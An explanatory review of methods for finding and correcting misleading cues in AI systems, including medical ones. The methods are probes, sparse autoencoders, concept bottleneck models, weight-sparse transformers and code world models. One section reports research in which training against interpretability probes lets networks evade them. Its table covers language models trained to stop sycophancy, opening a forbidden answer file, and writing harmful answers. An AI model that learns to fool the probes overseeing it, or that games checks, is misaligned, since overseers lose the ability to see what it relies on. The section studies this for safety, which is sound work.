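Fel and colleagues created the most extreme version of this problem by making pneumothorax and drains perfectly correlated in the training data. The 1,152 training X-rays came from 576 patients with both and 576 with neither. The test set had 100 patients: 25 with both, 25 with neither, 25 with only a pneumothorax and 25 with only a drain. They kept the weights of an existing X-ray network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its activations.

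The researchers found the misleading cues in two ways. The first used existing drain labels from an automatic detector. The second used an SAE and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. They took the 120 features that best separated the two groups of training images and showed Claude the five X-rays that activated each feature most. In one version, they told Claude about the drains and asked it to find tubes. In the other, they asked only for cues that were not evidence of pneumothorax.

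The first version kept 24 features and the second kept 38, with 18 in common. The second also picked out heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image's borders. No radiologist judged the features.

The researchers then ranked 600 other X-rays by how strongly they activated the chosen features and compared the top and bottom 40%, separately for patients with and without pneumothorax. This comparison gave a main direction for the penalty. They added other directions because drains vary in position and there may be several misleading cues.

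Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% without correction and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Penalties based on the drain labels closed most of this gap, and several penalties based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded 56.0%.

So a correction that doesn't use balanced training data can work about as well as training on balanced data, at least here. The claim that it works better is weak because each group has only 25 patients. One patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and the standard error at 56% is about ten points. Random guessing would average 50% in every group, so even the corrected classifier is far from useful in a hospital.

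The language model's version also depended on drain labels, although the model was not given them. The 600 X-rays contained equal numbers of patients with and without drains in each diagnostic group, and someone needs drain labels to assemble such a set. A hospital whose pneumothorax patients all had drains could not assemble one.

A radiologist might also have disagreed with the instructions, which listed signs that the patient was lying down among the misleading cues. Air in the chest collects in a different place when a patient lies down, so a network may need to take position into account to read the image correctly. Penalizing all reliance on position could make the network's readings worse.

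The method can express such exceptions. Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only when a chosen feature is active, which limits a rule to its context. They trained one classifier to recognize a breed of dog by its tongue when the tongue was visible and otherwise by its ears. Covering parts of the images confirmed that the classifier followed the rule. A doctor's correction for a narrow group of patients has the same structure, though nobody has tried the method on such a correction.

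### When training spoils the reading

The main objection to this kind of training is that it can make the tool it depends on unreliable. When training penalizes what a probe reads, it can reduce the penalty by changing the network's activations so that the probe misreads them. A doctor who checked the probe afterwards would see no sign of the drain, even though the diagnosis still depended on it. Barez's proposal has the same weakness, because it adjusts the weights until the investigator gives the required answer.

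This could not happen in the chest experiment, because the activations were fixed. Fel and colleagues therefore studied a network whose weights could all change. It had to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in every training photograph the background, land or water, matched the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% without a penalty to between 93% and 97.7% with one. The researchers found three ways the original probe could stop detecting the background.

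*The concept moves.* When the researchers kept penalizing the original direction, the network began to represent the background along a new one. They explain this with a small linear network in which a projection P completely removes the old direction:

change in W = −(Pw) × average(δx)

Here x is the unwanted feature, W holds the weights that write it into the activations, w holds the weights that read them, and δ is the error on each example. As long as x would help reduce the error, the average is not zero, and training writes x back into the activations along Pw, a direction the output already reads. The remedy is to find the direction again at regular intervals. Doing this every 50 steps raised the bird classifier's worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

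*The network erases the concept.* In the numerical example, Gradient × Input multiplies 3 by 2. Training can lower the product by shrinking the 3, so that the score stops using the drain, or by shrinking the 2, so that the network stops representing the drain. With this penalty on the last layer, even a new nonlinear probe failed to find the background, which suggests that it was gone. Erasure prevents reliance on the concept, but it also prevents any legitimate use of it and leaves an auditor nothing to read. Fel and colleagues can prevent erasure by blocking the part of the training signal that acts on the 2.

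*The concept persists in nonlinear form.* This happened with LEACE, an older method that makes the average activations the same with and without the concept. The activations can still differ in a way that only a nonlinear probe detects, as they did for black and white discs in Othello-GPT. At the layer of the bird network where the researchers applied LEACE, a new linear probe scored 0.59 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers.

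In most of the experiments, training a new linear probe was enough to find the concept again. The language-model tests below also use a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What training discouraged | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in when a user disputes a correct answer | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Opening a forbidden file of answers | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
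| Writing harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The large drops in the last two rows occurred when training could lower the penalty by directly changing the activations that the probe read. When the researchers used the probe's score only to reward or penalize what the model wrote, the original probe stayed at 0.87–0.90 for the forbidden file and 0.84–0.86 for harmful answers. Longer training made the drops larger. After 400 updates in one model, the original probe scored 0.30, meaning it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New probes still scored at least 0.83.

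Some researchers have argued that nobody should train against interpretability tools. Fel and colleagues reply that each kind of failure leaves a trace that a suitable probe can detect, so the risk should be measured carefully. This is a good reply for labelled concepts, since a radiologist with a set of X-rays labelled for drains, for example, can train a new probe after every correction. The reply doesn't help with a cue that nobody has named. Fel and colleagues also say that concepts may escape in other ways, and that they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models.

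A new probe also shows only that the network still represents the concept. To find out whether the network relies on it, the radiologist needs to test the network on patients who have the drain or the disease but not both. Results from a few dozen such patients, kept out of training, would be better evidence than any probe.

### Scanners and hospitals in pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, and every hospital stains and scans its slides a little differently. Networks that analyze the slides pick up these differences. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) compared several general-purpose pathology networks and found that some grouped slides by hospital much more strongly than others. The two networks trained on both images and text did this least.

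It also trained classifiers on the networks' activations, using data in which the hospital increasingly predicted the diagnosis. The classifiers' robustness to this correlation depended partly on how they combined the patches of a slide. An auditor who measured only how well the activations reveal the hospital would therefore miss part of what determines how much a classifier relies on it.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to remove such information from a system that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years. They had pairs of images of the same tissue from two scanners. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on a pathology network's activations, then trained a linear classifier on those features to tell the scanners apart. They chose to remove the features that the classifier weighted most heavily toward the second scanner.

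The gains were small. In the table, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The unfamiliar images came from tissue that the hospital had prepared or scanned differently, for example in thinner or thicker slices.

| Input to the relapse classifier | Two familiar scanners | Unfamiliar preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| All SAE features | 69.3 | 60.9 |
| 256 features removed | 69.6 | 61.0 |
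| 3,500 features removed | 69.2 | 62.2 |

The best result on unfamiliar images came from removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features. Some of that gain may come simply from the classifier being smaller, which makes it less able to fit accidental patterns. The original activations still did best on thin slices. All the data came from one collection, so the study shows little about how well the classifier would work across hospitals.

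### Steering radiology reports

*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write reports on chest X-rays. These models sometimes invent findings, miss real ones or get the location or severity wrong. The researchers switched off SAE features one at a time and counted these errors on 100 X-rays. They listed a feature for suppression if switching it off reduced the errors, and for boosting if switching it off increased them.

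When a model writes a report, the system sets the suppressed features to zero and doubles the boosted ones. If f is the original list of features and f′ the edited list, the activation h becomes

h′ = h + α(decode(f′) − decode(f))

where α sets the strength. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the SAE's own error, so anything the SAE failed to capture stays in the activation. The weights don't change, and a hospital could switch the correction off.

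On new X-rays, a combined quality score out of 100 rose from 31.5 to 33.2, from 33.3 to 35.7 and from 25.0 to 29.2 in the three models tested. The researchers chose the features using an error-counting program that also provides 40% of this score, which favors the method. But a separate measure of whether the reports mention the right findings also rose in all three models. The features worth boosting were similar across the models, but those worth suppressing were mostly different, so a list of harmful features for one model would be of little use for another.

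This method chooses features by their effect on the error count, without requiring anyone to interpret them. If a feature represents a small pneumothorax, which the model reports too often, setting that feature to zero could reduce the total number of errors but also remove the correct reports. A radiologist who knew what the feature represented might refuse to suppress it.

### Who made the judgment

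Of the five corrections described in most detail here, only the one to the sugar beet network relied on a domain expert's decision about what was irrelevant. For the profession classifier, the researchers judged the features. The chest-drain experiment used a language model's judgments of the features, along with labels from an automatic detector. The pathology correction used a linear classifier to choose features, and the radiology-report correction used an automatic error count.

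Experts have taken part in related work. Witte and colleagues describe an earlier method, ProtoMIL, in which experts identify irrelevant marks on slides, such as ink, and the system ignores the corresponding features. They leave review of their own features by a pathologist to future work. *Histoscope* reports a blinded study of features from another pathology network, in which two pathologists judged 82% of the sets of example images to show a single concept. This is evidence that pathologists can recognize features, but the study didn't test whether they can tell which ones a diagnosis should depend on.

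Automatic judges are cheaper, and they may be good enough for tubes and printed text. Nobody has shown that they are good enough for a patient's age, sex or position, where whether a classifier should use the feature depends on the disease. Researchers could test this by having radiologists judge the same 120 chest X-ray features that Claude scored, without seeing its scores, and then correcting two copies of the same classifier, one with each set of judgments. A radiologist could probably judge all 120 features in an afternoon, at five images per feature.

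## Networks and programs built to be readable

Probes, sparse autoencoders and weight edits all start with a trained network. Developers can instead design a system from the start so that an expert can read and change its parts. They can make a network compute named concepts on the way to its answer, train a network with so few connections that people can trace them, or have a language model write the world model as ordinary computer code.

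### A layer of named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) divides a network into two parts. The first, g, turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into scores for a short list of concepts that people chose in advance. The second, f, computes the answer from those scores alone, so the whole network is f(g(x)).

Training requires labels for the concepts, c, as well as for the answer, y. One version trains both parts together to minimize

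L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term is the error in the answer, the second adds up the errors in the concepts, and λ sets the weight of the concept errors. If λ is zero, this is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not correspond to anything a doctor would recognize. Another version trains f and g separately, giving f the true concepts instead of g's estimates.

The main test used about 36,000 knee X-rays. The network had to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Suppose the second part computes

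grade = 0.2 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.6 × spurs

and the first part scores narrowing at 1 and spurs at 2. The grade is 1.9. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and sees that the supposed spurs are an artifact of the image. She changes their score to 0, and the grade falls to 0.7. She doesn't need to know anything about activations.

In Koh and colleagues' tests, replacing two of the ten scores with their true values reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. A program took the true values from radiologists' stored labels, so no doctor had to notice a mistake. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that showing that a radiologist and the model together outperform either alone would require careful studies with people. The task also suited the method, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade.

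Building in the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. Without corrections, the typical error was 0.418 when both parts were trained together, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing color raised the share of wrong answers slightly, from 17.5% to 19.9%. Building in the concepts also made them easier to read. Linear probes on the ordinary knee network had a typical error of 0.68 on the concepts, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

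However, the radiologist's correction applies to only one patient. It doesn't change the weights, so a similar artifact could mislead the network on the next X-ray. The scores also don't show why the network reported spurs, because its first part is an ordinary image-recognition network.

### Hidden information in the scores

A more serious objection is that a concept's score can carry information about more than that concept, a problem known as leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. Training can improve the recommendations by encoding signs of spread in the score for grade.

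Suppose a score near 1 means a high-grade tumor. The network gives 0.95 to high-grade tumors that seem to have spread and 0.80 to those that don't. Both scores correctly indicate a high grade, so an accuracy test of the concept would show no error, but the second part of the network can use the difference to recommend different treatments. If a doctor sees a high-grade tumor with a score of 0.1 and corrects it to 1, she also unknowingly indicates that the cancer has spread.

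One can check for leakage by training two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts and one from the network's scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the true concepts do, they must contain extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses the gap between the two classifiers' performance to measure leakage.

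Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes, including an incomplete list of concepts and too little weight on the concepts during training. The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train the two parts separately, so that each score can only convey whether its concept is present.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead add a penalty during training. For yes-or-no concepts, it amounts to

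γ Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the score for concept j, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pushes all high-grade tumors toward the same score, whether or not they have spread. A larger γ pushes harder.

The table shows the results for the strongest penalty. Leakage here measures how much the scores reveal about relevant facts missing from the list, beyond what the listed concepts reveal, as a share of the uncertainty about those facts.

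| Images | Leakage, ordinary → penalized | Accuracy, ordinary → penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Objects held by a robot arm | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Everyday photographs | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |

The collapse in the first row shows that the network's near-perfect accuracy had depended on leaked information, because the listed concepts contained little information about the object's shape, which the network had to predict. The penalty barely reduced leakage in everyday photographs. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model could increase its errors, whereas corrections were more reliable with the penalty.

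*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so banning leakage makes models too inaccurate to use. A classifier without the concept "scales", for example, will struggle to recognize reptiles. The paper proposes allowing leakage but also training the model to answer correctly when a person has set all the concepts, so that corrections still help.

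This is a good argument for a doctor who mainly wants better answers, but a weaker one for an auditor, who wants to know what the answers depend on. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But the second part of such a model at least uses only what the doctor can see.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, but only because that design predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. So an auditor should also check that changing a concept changes the answer.

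### Transformers with few connections

A concept bottleneck makes one layer readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole calculation readable by removing most of the network's connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero. At that level, a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would keep about 1,000 of its million weights, an average of one per output.

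The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance on its task, which showed that the network was using it.

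The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit shows how someone could find an error by reading a network. In Python, a simple list ends with one square bracket, and a list inside another list ends with two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

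Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the network correctly predicts two closing brackets. With the same two brackets among 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and the network wrongly predicts one. Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict this failure on long lists, then confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

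Knowing the cause doesn't make the error easy to fix. Lowering the cutoff to 0.04 would correct the long list, but a simple list with one opening bracket among ten tokens has an average of 0.1, so the network would get that list wrong. No single cutoff would fix the error, because the fault is in the averaging.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models, and had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They took about a day to work out each circuit by hand, even though the tasks were far simpler than a diagnosis. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts of the model that also had other functions.

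A use of sparse models that might take less compute is to train one alongside an existing ordinary model, with maps that translate between their activations. In an early test, changing how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's prediction. Gao and colleagues suggest doing this for a narrow set of important tasks.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. If ordinary neurons are as easy to interpret as Cammarata argues, these interpretable weights are the main reason left to accept the drawbacks of sparsity.

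### World models written as code

A program can be easier to read than any network. The programs below are simulators that predict the results of actions, and they exist outside the network rather than in its activations.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position after each one, and determines when the game is over and who has won. The system replayed the recorded games in the program. When a prediction was wrong, the system sent the error to the language model, which tried again. A planner chose moves by using the finished program to simulate 1,000 continuations.

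The researchers tested the planner on ten games, including four they invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. In nine games, the planner beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as a planner that used the game's real code.

The least accurate program was for gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring. After 500 calls to the language model, the program predicted only about three quarters of new transitions correctly. Hidden cards also make the task harder, because the language model has to write code that works out which cards the opponent might hold.

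### Finding and fixing a rule

A program can pass all its tests and still lack an important rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a small board game with a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more material if the game reaches its move limit. The tiebreak decided 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. When the written rules omitted the tiebreak, a language model produced a program that could pass every test on random games. A planner using such a program scored 40.4% against one with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

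The expected harm is

cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is how often the rule matters in random play and N is the number of games in the test. With r at 2.5%, a test of 20 random games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. The cost here is about 9 percentage points.

Giving the language model more examples, even ones chosen to show the missing rule, did not repair the program. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models tested translate rules into code but do not infer missing ones, and that completing the written rules works better than adding examples. A person who knows the game could complete the rules without reading any code.

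Experts can also help by playing, since skilled play can expose faults that random play misses. In another game, designed to show this problem, a faulty program passed a test on 2,000 randomly played games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game played by a competent planner revealed the fault.

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, give an example from robotics in which one line makes the difference. Their system asks a language model for six different programs, adjusts the constants in each to fit recorded movements, and keeps the one that predicts best. For an arm with two joints, the core of the program is, in simplified form:

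```
elbow = elbow + gain * action
x = L * cos(shoulder) + L * cos(shoulder + elbow)
```

The first line turns the elbow and the second calculates the fingertip's horizontal position. The geometry is right, but an engineer would notice that nothing stops the elbow from folding too far. If it is at 2.7 radians and the action adds 0.3, the program puts it at 3.0, or about 172 degrees, which this arm can't reach. The repair goes between the two lines:

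```
elbow = max(-2.77, min(2.77, elbow))
```

Two runs of the system produced almost identical programs, but only one included this limit. Adding the limit to the program that lacked it raised its success rate to that of a planner using the real simulator. Removing it from the program that had it cut the success rate to 82.8%. Prediction error on the ordinary test hardly changed, because the recorded movements rarely reached the limit.

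This kind of correction lasts and applies whenever the elbow approaches its limit. Its effects on the fingertip follow automatically, and anyone can read or undo it. Edits to a network's weights rarely have all these properties.

### Where code fails

A program that reasons about objects needs a separate component to find them. When Bai and Xiong's system used simple color rules to get positions from camera images, it sometimes mistook which way the arm's elbow was bent, and its success rate with the arm fell from 100% to 54.8%. Better image processing restored the success rate to 100% without any change to the program, so an expert who blamed the program for the failures would have been wrong.

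With good image processing, the system averaged 87.6% on four simulated tasks using images alone, slightly above the 85.8% averaged by the best neural world model in the comparison. Video games are harder. *Mind-Studio* (2026), which writes programs for Atari games from detected objects, scored 48.7% on a measure of next-state prediction, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method.

Writing a program is not always the best way to perform well, either. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested agents on 25 public puzzle games whose rules players must discover. With GPT-5.5, agents that kept notes in words scored higher than agents that also had to maintain a program. When the program-writing agents were also told to simplify their programs, the two groups scored about the same. Only agents that also had to check their programs against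 recorded play beat the note-takers at both levels of reasoning effort tested. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, agents with notes and agents with checked programs both completed every level. The agents with programs scored slightly higher, 98.8 against 96.0, at more than three times the computing cost. The model may have seen these public games in training, but that applies to both kinds of agent.

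These agents also choose their own moves and may ignore the program, so correcting it might not change what they do. Lehrach and colleagues' planner must rely on the program because it has no other source of rules.

The largest obstacle for medicine is the lack of exact rules. A program can easily define anemia as a hemoglobin level below a certain value, but it is much harder to write a rule for how much a patient's fatigue should count, given her age, sleep and other illnesses. Medical programs are also harder to test than programs that model board games, where predicting the wrong board after a move means the program contains an error. A program that predicts recovery may still be right if the patient gets worse, because patients with identical notes can have different outcomes.

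### Choosing among the designs

| Design | What stays hidden | What an expert can change | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | How the network detects each concept; any leaked information | A concept's score, for one case at a time | None for knee X-rays and little for birds; potentially large if the list is incomplete and leakage is removed |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Circuits that nobody has traced | Single connections, with a researcher's help | 100–1,000 times the computation for the same ability |
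| Program | How the system recognizes objects | Any rule, for all later cases | Little in games with clear rules; unusable where nobody can state the rules |

For a hospital, the most practical choice may be to combine two of these approaches. A network could produce a list of findings from an X-ray, each rounded to yes or no to prevent leakage, and a program could apply the hospital's written guidelines to the list. A radiologist could correct a finding for one patient or a guideline for everyone. The network would still be an ordinary one, so experts would still need probes, interventions and well-chosen test cases to find out whether it detects a collapsed lung or only the drain beside it.
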